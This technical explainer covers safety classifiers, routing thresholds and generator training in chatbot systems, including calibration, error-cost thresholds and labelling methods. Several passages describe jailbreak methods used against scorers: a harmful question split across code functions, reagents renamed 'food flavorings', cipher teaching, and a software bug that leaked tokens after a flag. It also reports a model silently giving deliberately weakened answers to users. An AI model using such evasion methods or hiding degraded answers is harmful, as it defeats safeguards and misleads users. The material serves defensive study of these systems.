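# Separating safety classifiers, routing rules and generator training in language model systems

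## What are the scorer, the routing rule and the generator?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is usually several programs working in sequence. The generator is a large language model, a neural network that writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers it uses to produce text. The scorers are classifiers that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to break the company's usage policy, for instance by helping someone make a weapon. The routing rule determines from these scores, and sometimes from facts about the user's account, whether the system answers, refuses, checks further, or hands the request to another model.

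Companies build these stacks because a generator trained to refuse harmful requests does not do so reliably. Users find jailbreaks, prompts that get round the training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, using jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of training. The model refused 14% of them by itself and over 95% with scorers on its input and output.

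### One request through the stack

In this example, whose request and scores are invented, a user asks how a bacterial toxin damages nerve cells and how laboratories measure its strength. Before the generator writes anything, a scorer gives the question a score of 0.004. The routing rule compares this with a threshold of 0.02, the score at which the system changes its action. The score is lower, so the generator begins. As the answer streams to the screen, a scorer updates the score every few words. The score stays near 0.006 while the answer explains what the toxin does to nerves, then rises to 0.03 when the answer turns to preparing samples. This is above the threshold, so the rule stops the generator. The rule would refuse outright only at 0.30, so it passes the question to an older, weaker model, which answers in more general terms.

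The 0.03 is the violation probability, p, which is the probability that the exchange (the request and its answer together) breaks the policy, given the text the scorer has processed. In a fallback, a different and usually less capable model answers a flagged request, because a weaker model should be less able to give dangerous help. Real systems work in much the same way. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, six current Claude models have classifiers that can decline a request before any output or partway through the answer.

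A score can be read as a probability only if the scorer is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match observed frequencies. If a calibrated scorer gives each of a thousand exchanges a score of 0.03, about thirty are violations and about 970 are harmless. Flagging them all catches the violations but also produces about 970 false positives, harmless exchanges that the system flags. Letting them all through produces about thirty false negatives, violations that the system misses.

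Which outcome is worse depends on the error costs, meaning how bad the operator considers each kind of mistake. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the cutoff for the simplest case, with only two actions: flag when p is at least C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP and C_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. If one missed violation is as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold is 0.02. Data about toxins can't supply the 49, so somebody has to choose it. A rule with three actions, like the one above, needs a cost for each action. Gans, an economist, calls these costs "preferences", but machine-learning researchers use "preference data" to mean judgements of which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

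A system can also escalate a doubtful case by sending the exchange to a more accurate scorer, or to a human, before deciding. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out which category of biological threat it falls under, if any. On a deliberately hard test set, the slower model caught 84% of the content it should have caught, and 35% of what it flagged was a false positive. OpenAI chose to accept more false positives in return for fewer misses.

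### What the parts are made of

A scorer consists of weights, usually far fewer than the generator has. Anthropic's researchers make theirs by fine-tuning a smaller language model, which means training it further on a narrower task, to output a number. For training examples, Sharma and colleagues wrote a constitution, a list of allowed and forbidden content in ordinary language, and had a language model write requests and answers to fit the entries. The list allowed explaining high-school chemistry and forbade purifying restricted chemicals. A safety team changes such a scorer by editing the list and training again. This took Anthropic several weeks when it narrowed the biology scorer for its model Claude Fable 5, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Some scorers don't need retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take a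 written policy as part of their input, so developers can revise it at any time, as Digital Watch reported in *OpenAI unveils new gpt-oss-safeguard models for adaptive content safety*.

The routing rule doesn't need weights. It can be ordinary software with thresholds, a table that pairs each kind of violation with an action, and perhaps a check on the account. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a request for Opus 5 that the cybersecurity classifier flags may go to Opus 4.8, while an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning is simply blocked. Engineers can edit a table like that without training anything, and customers control parts of it. A developer can name up to three fallback models in one line of code, and a user of the Claude app can turn off automatic fallbacks in the settings.

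The action for a given kind of request can therefore change. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, flagged requests about building large AI models got deliberately weakened answers, and users were not told. Fortune (2026) reported the backlash. Anthropic now says all its fallbacks are visible, with a label naming the model that answered.

The software that carries out the routing rule can also fail while the scorer works. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme that offered money for successful attacks. One report seemed at first to show a jailbreak that worked on everything. The scorer had flagged the answers, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag.

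The generator is the largest part and the slowest to change. Its developer first pretrains it on a very large amount of text. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. The pretrained network can continue any text, including harmful text. The developer then fine-tunes it on sample conversations, called demonstrations, in which the assistant answers as it should. Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning, in which the network writes answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely. Rewards can come from preference data, from checking whether a sum is right, or from a score for one particular fault. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user regardless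 of merit, and used that score as a reward. A score can therefore be used outside the generator while people are using it, or earlier, in training, to adjust its weights.

The same training teaches the model to refuse, which it can do without a scorer. Users and developers can easily confuse the model's own refusal with a classifier's block. In its billing guide for Fable 5, Anthropic explains that both reach the developer labelled "refusal", and that only an additional field identifies the classifier responsible.

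Changing policy through the generator means training it further and then retesting everything else the model does. Even at the pace of 2026, OpenAI published the safety reports for two successive generators, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), eight weeks apart. For both generators, OpenAI ran its main content tests with the system-level safeguards off to see how well training alone worked. By contrast, OpenAI tested the GPT-5 monitor, a scorer, separately from the generator.

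### What a scorer reads

An input scorer reads the request before the generator starts. The request can include more than the user's message. Anthropic's checks on Opus 5, for example, cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so people can trigger a check with text they never typed.

An output scorer reads only the answer. In Sharma and colleagues' system, it produced a new score at every token to estimate whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the software stopped the stream as soon as a score passed the threshold.

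An exchange scorer reads the answer together with its prompt. Anthropic moved to this design because attackers had learned to get past both the input scorer and the output scorer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful question through the functions of a computer program, where the input scorer missed it. Others had the model refer to dangerous reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent to a scorer that reads only the answer. To fix this, the researchers gave an input scorer the answer to read as well, without any special training.

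They then compared the exchange scorer with the old pair. They set the thresholds so that each system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions, and an attack counted as high-risk if it succeeded on more than five of the questions. The old pair let through 13 high-risk attacks in 695,000 queries, and the exchange scorer let through 2 in 226,000, less than half the rate. Four attacks got past the old pair on all eight questions, after 27 hours on average. Only one got past the exchange scorer on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

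But chance could account for much of the difference, because the old rate would have produced only about four high-risk attacks in 226,000 queries, rather than two. The two systems also guarded different generators, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. A better argument for the exchange scorer is that a coded answer often makes sense only next to the prompt that set up the code. The exchange scorer used about 50% more computation than the old pair.

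The scorers described so far are external, meaning that they are separate models that read text. A probe is a small classifier that reads the generator's activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to each token. The simplest probe multiplies those numbers by a list of learned weights, adds a constant to the sum, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1. Because the generator has already computed the activations, running the probe adds very little computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that probes and external scorers detect partly different signs of harm, and its final design combines them. OpenAI added scorers of this kind, which it calls activation classifiers, with GPT-5.6. These classifiers can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it.

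Probes are slightly harder to separate from the generator than external scorers are. A probe depends on the internal activations of one network, so a new generator generally needs a new probe, whereas the company can keep using an external scorer because it reads text.

### Joint designs and early moderation models

*DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) combined the generator and the scorer in one network, with shared layers feeding two outputs. One output gave the probability of each possible next token. The other gave the probability that the text would belong to the desired class, such as non-toxic text, if that token were added. The system raised the second probability to a power γ, multiplied it by the first, and chose the next token from the result. Training minimised the ordinary language-modelling loss plus γ times the classification loss, so labelled examples of bad text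 also changed the weights used to generate text.

The researchers gave toxic prompts to a chatbot with 400 million parameters and had an independent classifier judge the replies. The classifier rated 90% of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 61% for the ordinary chatbot and 75% when a separate scorer picked among the chatbot's finished candidates. Quality in normal conversation hardly changed. With the language model's weights frozen, DIRECTOR's figure fell to 78%, which suggests that much of the gain came from letting generation and classification share trained weights. These results support joint training, though they are old and come from a small model.

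DIRECTOR's operator could still adjust γ after training, and setting it to zero switched the classifier off. But DIRECTOR worked token by token and never produced a p for the whole exchange that a rule could use to refuse, escalate or change models.

Separate moderation models offered that from the start. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, opened to developers in 2022, took in text and returned a score for each of several categories, such as hate or violence. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, was a language model fine-tuned to label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. The newest systems have superseded these models, DIRECTOR, and Sharma and colleagues' pairing of separate input and output scorers. In 2026, the large companies still keep the scorers apart from the generator's text output, but they use more scorers and train the generator as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026)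 lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection as Astra's defences against cyber misuse.

### Which decisions belong in which part

Suppose a company wants to be stricter about toxins. It could lower the routing threshold the same day. It could retrain the scorer, either with a rewritten constitution or with the same constitution and a heavier penalty for missed violations. It could also train the generator to refuse more. Any of these changes might stop the same harmful answer, but they differ in how quickly they can be made, what else they affect, and how easily the company can reverse them.

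Gans asks whether training should aim at accurate probabilities or directly at the preferred actions. He argues that, under stated conditions, it is better to learn the probabilities first and decide how much weight to give each kind of error afterwards, because training that already favours one weighting can blur distinctions that no later threshold can restore. His conclusion can reverse when the people who must act on the probabilities find them hard to use.

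Companies do not always keep these parts separate. OpenAI trains the router that picks between GPT-5's fast model and its reasoning model, using signals that include preference rates. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra's generator to be able to refuse more strictly when a user is flagged as potentially high risk. The stricter policy is in the generator's weights, but the decision about which users it applies to is made outside the generator.

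## Can a safety scorer be trained without preference data?

A safety scorer can be trained without preference data as long as a labeller can decide from a single exchange whether it breaks the policy. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers this way, using examples labelled yes or no.

Gans uses "preference" for error costs as well as for choices between answers, which can mislead. By "preference-free" training of a scorer, he means that the loss counts both kinds of error equally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a generator on people's judgements, the preferences are choices between answers. Training a scorer can involve one kind of preference without the other. If a company trains on yes/no labels but counts each missed violation ten times, it has used no preference data, yet its error costs have shaped the scorer's weights. If it trains on comparisons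 with an unweighted loss, it has used preference data but has not given either kind of error extra weight.

### What comparisons leave out

Companies use comparisons to train a reward model, a network that should give better answers higher rewards. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, set it out, the chance that answer z1 beats answer z2 for a prompt x is

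P(z1 beats z2) = σ(r(x, z1) − r(x, z2)),

where r is the reward and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a chance of 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the rewards enters the formula. If we add some amount c(x) to both, it cancels:

(r(x, z1) + c(x)) − (r(x, z2) + c(x)) = r(x, z1) − r(x, z2).

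The amount can be different for every prompt, so comparisons within prompts can't establish a common zero point, and a threshold needs one.

Suppose one user asks how to purify a toxin and another asks how a vaccine against it works. The generator writes two answers to each. Both toxin answers break the policy, but raters choose the milder one, which leaves out some steps. Both vaccine answers are harmless, and raters choose the clearer one. The table shows two sets of invented rewards. In both sets, the chosen answer to each question has a reward 2 higher than the other answer.

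| Answer | Breaks the policy? | Rewards, set A | Rewards, set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, some steps missing (winner) | Yes | 3 | −2 |
| Toxin, complete | Yes | 1 | −4 |
| Vaccine, clear (winner) | No | 1 | 1 |
| Vaccine, muddled | No | −1 | −1 |

With set A, a rule that blocks every answer with a reward below zero lets both toxin answers through and blocks the muddled vaccine answer. No other cutoff works, because the milder toxin answer has the highest reward of the four. With set B, a cutoff of −1.5 sorts all four correctly. Both sets fit the comparisons equally well, so collecting more comparisons would not help the company choose between the sets.

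The missing zero point does not affect RLHF itself. In the solution Gans gives, the trained generator's probability for an answer is its probability before training times exp(r/λ), where λ controls how far training can move the generator. The results are then rescaled so that the probabilities for each prompt add to one. Adding c(x) to r multiplies every answer's probability for that prompt by the same factor, which the rescaling removes.

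Despite this problem, one network scores all the prompts and may well give most harmful answers low rewards. But the company could only find this out, and choose a cutoff, by checking the rewards against answers that people had already labelled as violations or not. It could also compare every answer with a standard refusal of the same prompt, and use the refusal's reward as the zero point. This fixes the offset, because it turns the comparison into something close to a yes/no judgement of whether refusing would have been better. However, raters may also prefer a refusal to a harmless answer that is wrong, so this method mixes quality with safety.

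Li and colleagues started with absolute safety ratings but converted them into preference pairs. Their method has a language model rate each answer from 0 to 1 on safety rules. From a pool of 100 rules, it picks the five on which the two answers differ most, with some allowance for relevance to the prompt. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one. The pairs don't record how safe either answer was, since averages of 0.1 and 0.2 produce the same label as averages of 0.8 and 0.9. The labels were still good for ranking, and in January 2025 the reward model trained on them had the best safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard, ahead of more than 160 others.

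### Labels from people

A yes/no label applies to a single exchange, so it fixes the level of the score. Log loss is −log p when the label is yes and −log(1 − p) when it is no. If the scorer gives a real violation a p of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. Subtracting 5 from the underlying score before applying σ, a shift that made no difference to the comparisons, lowers p to 0.06 and raises the loss to 2.9.

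People are the most direct source of such labels. The company writes down its policy, and labellers read one exchange at a time and mark whether it breaks the policy. The company can settle disagreements by majority vote or keep the split, in which case an exchange that four of six labellers call a violation gets a label of 0.67.

How often people agree depends on what they have to judge. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) collected judgements from six people on 200 prompts. The votes tied on one prompt when people judged whether the request had a fictional setting, on 17 when they judged whether the user wanted a specific method, and on 20 when they judged whether the user presented the request as study or research. Some of those 20 ties may come from the forms, which split the study question into two boxes for four of the raters.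 These questions are about what a prompt contains, and people may well agree less about whether an exchange breaks a whole policy.

### Labels from a constitution

Human labelling is slow, and few people can judge dangerous chemistry. Sharma and colleagues therefore generated their examples from a constitution, so they knew each example's intended label before a model wrote it.

A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests covering every entry on the allowed and forbidden lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. The researchers then augment the data by adding altered copies of the examples. They translate them, paraphrase them, change the developer's standing instructions, or wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these. These changes should preserve the meaning, so each copy keeps its original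 label. For some of the scorers, another model also invents new attacks. To reduce false positives, the researchers add a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers from outside contractors.

They then fine-tune a language model on all of this. The input scorer reads the request inside a template that asks whether it is harmful, and learns to complete the reply. The output scorer learns to predict the label of the whole answer from each opening stretch of it. Its loss is

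L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p(y = 1 | first T′ tokens)),

where the sum runs over every position T′ in the answer, y is the label, and BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the log loss described above. L_NTP is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, and here λ sets how much it counts. It is there to stop the model from fitting the labels too narrowly. Nothing in the formula compares two answers.

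One version of the training data did include preference datasets, but as a source of harmless text, so it made no difference which answer was preferred.

Adding examples written from the allowed list improved robustness to jailbreaks by over 40%, compared with using the fixed harmless pool alone. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because the researchers set their thresholds according to how many harmless requests they are willing to block. A scorer that distinguishes school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a stricter threshold with the same number of false positives. It also helped to include harmful material from outside chemistry, such as requests about other crimes, and label it as harmless for this scorer.

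Generated labels can be wrong. The model that generated attacks also generated supposedly benign examples, but these were so close to the forbidden topics that the researchers left out the whole source when training their later chemical-weapons scorers.

### Labels copied from a larger scorer

A company that has one good scorer can use it to label examples for training others. Cunningham and colleagues did this for their probe. They fine-tuned a scorer from Claude Sonnet 4, ran it on the training exchanges, and trained the probe to match its scores. These scores are soft labels, so an exchange might get 0.7 where its original hard label was 1. In principle, a soft label carries more information because it shows which cases are doubtful.

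A footnote reports that soft and hard labels led to similar performance in practice, but it gives no figures and covers only this one probe, so it would be rash to conclude that soft labels never help. The larger scorer had learned from synthetic yes/no examples, so copying it did not bring in preference data. A larger scorer can also label text that wasn't written for training, such as real conversations. But a scorer trained on those labels learns the larger scorer's mistakes too.

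### When yes/no labels are enough

To be scored without preference data, a property has to be absolute, meaning that a labeller can judge it without seeing a second answer. "Contains a method for purifying the toxin" is absolute, while "is the more tactful reply" isn't. Many kinds of harm come in degrees, but a cutoff can turn a degree into a yes or a no. In their bug bounty, Sharma and colleagues scored answers by how many expected technical details they contained, and counted a jailbreak as successful if the score was at least half that of an unguarded model. Somebody has to choose the cutoff, and an answer just above it gets the same label as one far above it.

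The company also has to be able to write the policy down, which sometimes means replacing the real question with an easier one. It is hard to judge whether a message in an unknown cipher is harmful, so the template for the chemistry input scorer treats every attempt to teach the model a cipher as a violation. Labellers can apply that rule consistently, but it also flags people who are playing with puzzles.

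Labellers then have to agree on what the policy means. If they split evenly on a type of request, a well-calibrated scorer will give it about 0.5, the same score it will give a request whose purpose is unclear from the text. The routing rule can't distinguish the two cases, even though rewriting the policy would help only with the disagreement.

Using a model as the labeller makes the labels more consistent, but the model can repeat the same error. Lyu and Rahmani compared Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, with their human panel. It matched the panel's majority on 94% of prompts when judging whether the user wanted a specific method, but on only 76% when judging whether the user wanted step-by-step instructions. In all 43 of its errors on the second question, it labelled the prompt as a request for steps when most of the panel did not. These percentages exclude eight prompts for which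 the model wrote a refusal or a message of support instead of usable labels. All eight were among the 22 prompts about self-harm that the researchers had marked as harmful. A labelling model with its own safety training can therefore fail to label the examples a safety scorer most needs.

Finally, the examples have to cover the traffic that the scorer will see. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to real traffic could improve their scorers. A company may also need a more capable scorer. Sharma and colleagues' chemistry scorers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. The researchers suspect that the scorers didn't understand the chemistry well enough. At the same level of robustness, larger scorers generally made fewer of these errors.

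### Where comparisons still help

Comparisons are useful for judging qualities that vary by degree. Several answers may all satisfy the policy while one is clearer, kinder or better organised, and a rater can often pick the best one without being able to say how good it is. Comparisons are also useful for judging refusals, since a curt refusal and a helpful one may be equally safe.

Gans describes systems in which the generator writes several candidate answers and a scorer selects one. A reward model trained on comparisons can do this well, because all the candidates answer the same prompt and so share the same c(x). Such a system could first use a yes/no scorer to remove candidates that probably break the policy, then rank the rest with the reward model. If no candidates remain, the system refuses, whereas the reward model alone would return the mildest violation.

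### Systems that use both

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used preference pairs to produce better yes/no training examples for CHILLGuard, a scorer for Chinese-language prompts and answers. The scorer is built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and its initial training set had about 405,000 examples. Four language models voted on whether each example was safe, and a fifth broke ties.

The researchers then had a second language model rewrite each example four times, to make the harmful ones harder to spot. They trained the scorer on the originals and rewrites together, and checked which rewrites it misclassified. They used these results to make preference pairs, ranking rewrites the scorer got wrong above those it got right. Ratings of writing quality also affected the pairing. They trained the rewriting model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to favour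 the preferred outputs without needing a separate reward model. The improved rewriter produced a new batch, and the researchers trained a fresh scorer on yes/no labels, using the preference pairs only for the rewriter.

The table gives F1 on the researchers' own test set for scorers with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a scorer both catches most violations and is usually right when it flags something.

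| Training examples | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 63.8 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| With rewrites, rewriter not trained on pairs | 77.4 | 85.5 | 84.4 |
| With rewrites after standard DPO | 72.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| With rewrites after the researchers' own form of DPO | 82.7 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

Rewriting alone accounted for at least half of the total gain at every scorer size. Training the rewriter on preferences with the researchers' own form of DPO added another four to five points. During training, this version adjusts how far the rewriter can move from its starting point. With standard DPO, the smallest scorer did worse than it did with the untrained rewriter.

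The design can also reward mislabelled examples. If a rewrite makes a harmful request harmless but keeps its old label, the scorer is marked wrong for judging it correctly, and the preference step rewards the rewriter. The test set came from the same process as the training data, which probably inflates the results. On three outside collections of answers, the 8B scorer averaged 79, while Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model, averaged 83.

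Lyu and Rahmani turned absolute judgements into preferences. Their labelling model recorded the topic of each prompt and nine yes/no facts about the prompt and the answer, such as whether the user wanted a method and whether the answer was a refusal. Eight written rules turned these facts into one of five verdicts, ranked from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. When two answers to the same prompt had different verdicts, the answer with the better verdict was preferred. They stored every step, so anyone can recompute a label without running the model again.

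This method also differs from Li and colleagues' in how it handles pairs of harmful answers. If both answers count as harmful compliance, the verdicts tie and the pair gets no label, so the milder answer is never marked as better. Of 481 candidate pairs, 11 tied and five included an answer that no rule covered.

The researchers used the remaining 465 pairs to train a generator, Google's Gemma-4-12B, with DPO. On average over five training runs, it refused 41% of harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones and 85% of toxic prompts. The researchers also asked the labelling model to choose the verdicts directly. In a comparison on 443 pairs, the direct verdicts reversed 93 of the rule-based preferences. Generators trained on the rule-based labels refused the harmless prompts about five percentage points less often than those trained on the direct verdicts, with no detectable difference on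 the toxic prompts.

That result is promising, but the rule-based method selected the pairs itself, and the researchers designed the comparison after seeing their main results. They also counted refusals without checking whether the other answers were safe or useful. None of this tests a scorer, although the stored verdicts could train one directly, without first being turned into pairs.

### Yes/no labels are value judgements too

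A yes/no label is just as much a value judgement as a comparison. CHILLGuard's labels follow 31 categories based on Chinese regulations, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values". Llama Guard 3 gets an F1 of 45 on a test that uses these labels. Some of the shortfall may come from weaker Chinese, but some must come from a different definition of a violation. Qwen3Guard, another 8B scorer, gets 52 in its "loose" setting and 77 in its "strict" one.

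A scorer can also pick up values from the model it is trained from. Sharma and colleagues got better scorers by starting from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained than from one already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They suspect that the earlier training had instilled a different standard of harm from the constitution's, perhaps one that treated any discussion of explosives as dangerous when the constitution covered only chemical weapons. A version trained only to be helpful was also a worse starting point than the pretrained one, which suggests that other kinds of earlier training can also make a scorer worse.

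A scorer trained "without preference data" still learns somebody's values. Its p is the probability that an exchange breaks a particular policy, as particular labellers or models understood it. Gans's "preference-free" training doesn't remove these values either, because he defines an acceptable answer as one the operator's policy allows.

A written policy lets people find the judgement they disagree with. Under Lyu and Rahmani's rules, for example, any substantive answer to a how-to question on a sensitive topic counts as harmful compliance, even if it offers a safe alternative. A critic can point to that rule and propose a change. With only a comparison between two answers, the critic would have to guess why the rater preferred one. But as Lyu and Rahmani point out, writing a rule down does not make it right. The labels also don't determine how much worse it is to miss a violation than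 to block a harmless request.

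## Should the cost of errors go into the scorer's training or into the threshold?

The cost of errors should usually go into the threshold. A company can change a threshold without retraining anything, and a training loss that counts missed violations more heavily can make the scorer worse at telling cases apart. This argument comes from economists. Gans proved a theorem about it, and *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on image classifiers. But the theorem has conditions that some scorers don't meet, and it doesn't cover the loss that Anthropic uses to train its probe.

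### The rule for two actions

Gans's threshold formula comes from comparing the expected costs of blocking an exchange and letting it through, when a correct decision costs nothing. Blocking is a mistake only if the exchange is harmless, which has probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Letting the exchange through is a mistake only if it breaks the policy, so the expected cost is p · C_FN. The system should block when blocking costs no more than letting through:

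(1 − p) · C_FP ≤ p · C_FN, or p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false positive costs 8 and a missed violation costs 92, the threshold is 0.08. At 0.08, flagging and not flagging both have an expected cost of 7.36. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of 2 and 23 give the same threshold.

Gans makes "acceptable" the positive class when he applies his results to language models, the reverse of the convention here, so a false positive is a violation that reaches the user. With the same costs, the system shows an answer if it is at least 92% likely to be acceptable, which is the same rule.

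### Putting the costs into the loss

The other option is to build the costs into training. Unweighted log loss is strictly proper, meaning that the expected loss is lowest only when the scorer gives the true probability. Class-weighted log loss multiplies the loss on violations by w1 and the loss on harmless exchanges by w0. If the true probability is p and the scorer gives s, the expected loss is

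−w1 · p · log s − w0 · (1 − p) · log(1 − s).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives the best score:

s = w1 · p / (w1 · p + w0 · (1 − p)).

With weights of 10 and 1, a scorer that has learned perfectly gives 0.345 to an exchange whose true probability is 0.05, because the weights multiply the odds by ten, from 1:19 to 10:19.

Developers who weight the loss often keep a default cutoff of 0.5. Under these weights, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 1/11, or 0.091, which is the threshold that the two-action rule gives for costs of 1 and 10. In general, if w0 : w1 equals C_FP : C_FN and both scorers learn their target probabilities exactly, the weighted scorer with a cutoff of 0.5 blocks the same exchanges as an unweighted scorer with the threshold from the rule.

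The company can also undo the weights later. Suppose it decides that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, so the probability threshold should be 1/21. The weighted scorer gives an exchange with that probability a score of 1/3, so lowering the cutoff from 1/2 to 1/3 applies the new costs. Autor and colleagues give a formula for any number of classes, which divides each score by its class's weight and then rescales the results to add to one.

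### What weighting does to learning

In practice, however, data and network size are limited, and developers stop training early or penalise large weights to prevent overfitting. Gans combines these constraints into a single learning cost, which rises as the scorer becomes more informative. In his model, training produces the scorer with the lowest sum of expected loss and learning cost. He doesn't model any particular training algorithm.

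The argument uses the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss possible for a given true probability p. For unweighted log loss, it is −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Suppose 5% of exchanges are violations. A scorer that can't tell violations from other exchanges gives every exchange 0.05, and the Bayes risk is 0.1985. A better scorer divides the exchanges into two equal groups, with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.09. Learning this distinction lowers the average Bayes risk by 0.0192, to 0.1793.

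Weighting the loss to match error costs of 92 and 8 gives harmless exchanges a weight of 0.087 when violations have a weight of 1. With these weights, the same distinction lowers the loss by only 0.0134. If learning the distinction carries a penalty of 0.015, a scorer trained on the unweighted loss will learn it, but one trained on the weighted loss won't.

Gans calls this condition the diminishing value of information. As training puts more weight on one kind of error, each gain in information lowers the loss by less. Autor and colleagues explain why. If the loss counts violations 99 times as heavily as non-violations, the best score is already 0.92 when the true probability is 0.1, and 0.99 when it is 0.5. Learning which probability is correct hardly changes the score, so it hardly changes the loss.

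The effect is smaller at low probabilities. With the weights of 1 and 0.087, the reduction in weighted loss from a very fine distinction is 16% of the reduction in unweighted loss around 0.5, and 66% around 0.05. Most traffic is harmless, so most of a safety scorer's probabilities fall in the range where weighting violations does less damage.

Gans uses the diminishing-value condition to prove that the weighted scorer's probabilities are a contraction of the unweighted scorer's, meaning that they have the same average but lie closer to it. These are the true probabilities for each group of exchanges that a scorer can distinguish, after undoing the weights. Each scorer minimizes the total of Bayes risk and learning cost for its own loss, so swapping the two scorers can't lower either total. Adding the two resulting inequalities cancels the learning costs and leaves an inequality between Bayes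 risks. If the weighted scorer were the more informative one, that inequality would contradict the diminishing-value condition.

Gans also solves one example exactly, in which the variance of the probabilities is (1 − t)/k. Here t runs from 0 for no built-in preferences to 1 for the maximum, and k sets the learning cost. With k = 625, the probabilities could be 0.01 and 0.09 at t = 0, and 0.03 and 0.07 at t = 0.75. He chose the loss in this example to keep the algebra simple, so t doesn't correspond to any particular error costs.

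### Why a threshold can't restore the lost distinctions

The table shows what these two sets of probabilities mean for 1,000 exchanges, of which 50 are violations. Each scorer divides the exchanges into two groups of 500. A false positive costs 8 and a miss costs 92, so the threshold is 0.08.

| | Probabilities 0.01 and 0.09 | Probabilities 0.03 and 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges blocked | 500 | 0 |
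| False positives | 455 | 0 |
| Missed violations | 5 | 50 |
| Average cost per exchange | 4.10 | 4.60 |

Lowering the threshold doesn't help. A threshold of 0.06 blocks the group that the contracted scorer rates at 0.07, and the average cost rises to 5.10. Blocking everything costs 7.60. The company's best option with this scorer is to block nothing, which it could have done without a scorer.

The contracted scorer has mixed up the old groups. Its 0.07 group could consist of 375 exchanges from the old 0.09 group and 125 from the old 0.01 group, and no threshold can separate them because they all have the same score. The damage would be easier to repair if training had only squeezed the scores together, giving 0.03 to every exchange in the old 0.01 group and 0.07 to every exchange in the old 0.09 group. The groups would still be intact, and the company could recover the true probabilities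 by measuring the share of violations in each.

The same reasoning shows why the more informative scorer is never worse, whatever the error costs, including those the weighted loss was designed for. A company with the 0.01 and 0.09 scorer could imitate the contracted one by randomly moving a quarter of each group into the other, so it can always do at least as well. The more informative scorer is not always better, though. With a threshold of 0.20, neither scorer would block anything, so their error costs would be the same.

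### Where the theorem can fail

The argument depends on how the developer scales the weights. In the example above, the larger weight was 1. A developer could instead leave the weight on harmless exchanges at 1 and raise the weight on violations to 11.5. The ratio is the same, but distinguishing 0.01 from 0.09 then lowers the loss by 0.154, eight times as much as with unweighted loss. A scorer trained with these weights may therefore learn more than one trained without weights. Gans shows that, for class-weighted log loss, his condition holds at every probability only if neither weight is above 1.

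This is partly a matter of scale, because multiplying the whole loss by 11.5 has the same effect in the model as dividing the learning cost by 11.5. The developer could scale up the unweighted loss too. A fair comparison has to hold the scale fixed, but there is more than one reasonable way to do that. Autor and colleagues choose weights that leave the loss unchanged for a scorer that gives every example the average probability. In the worked example, these weights are about 1.29 and 0.11, and the distinction lowers the loss by 0.0172, only 10% less than the reduction with the unweighted loss. The size and even the direction of the effect can therefore depend on the scaling.

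Gans also assumes that one of the two scorers is more informative than the other, which isn't always true. One might separate low probabilities better and the other high ones, and then the better choice depends on the threshold. Without this assumption, he can show only that the more heavily weighted scorer isn't strictly more informative. The assumption is reasonable if the learning cost comes from a single limit, such as the size of the network, and less so if several limits interact.

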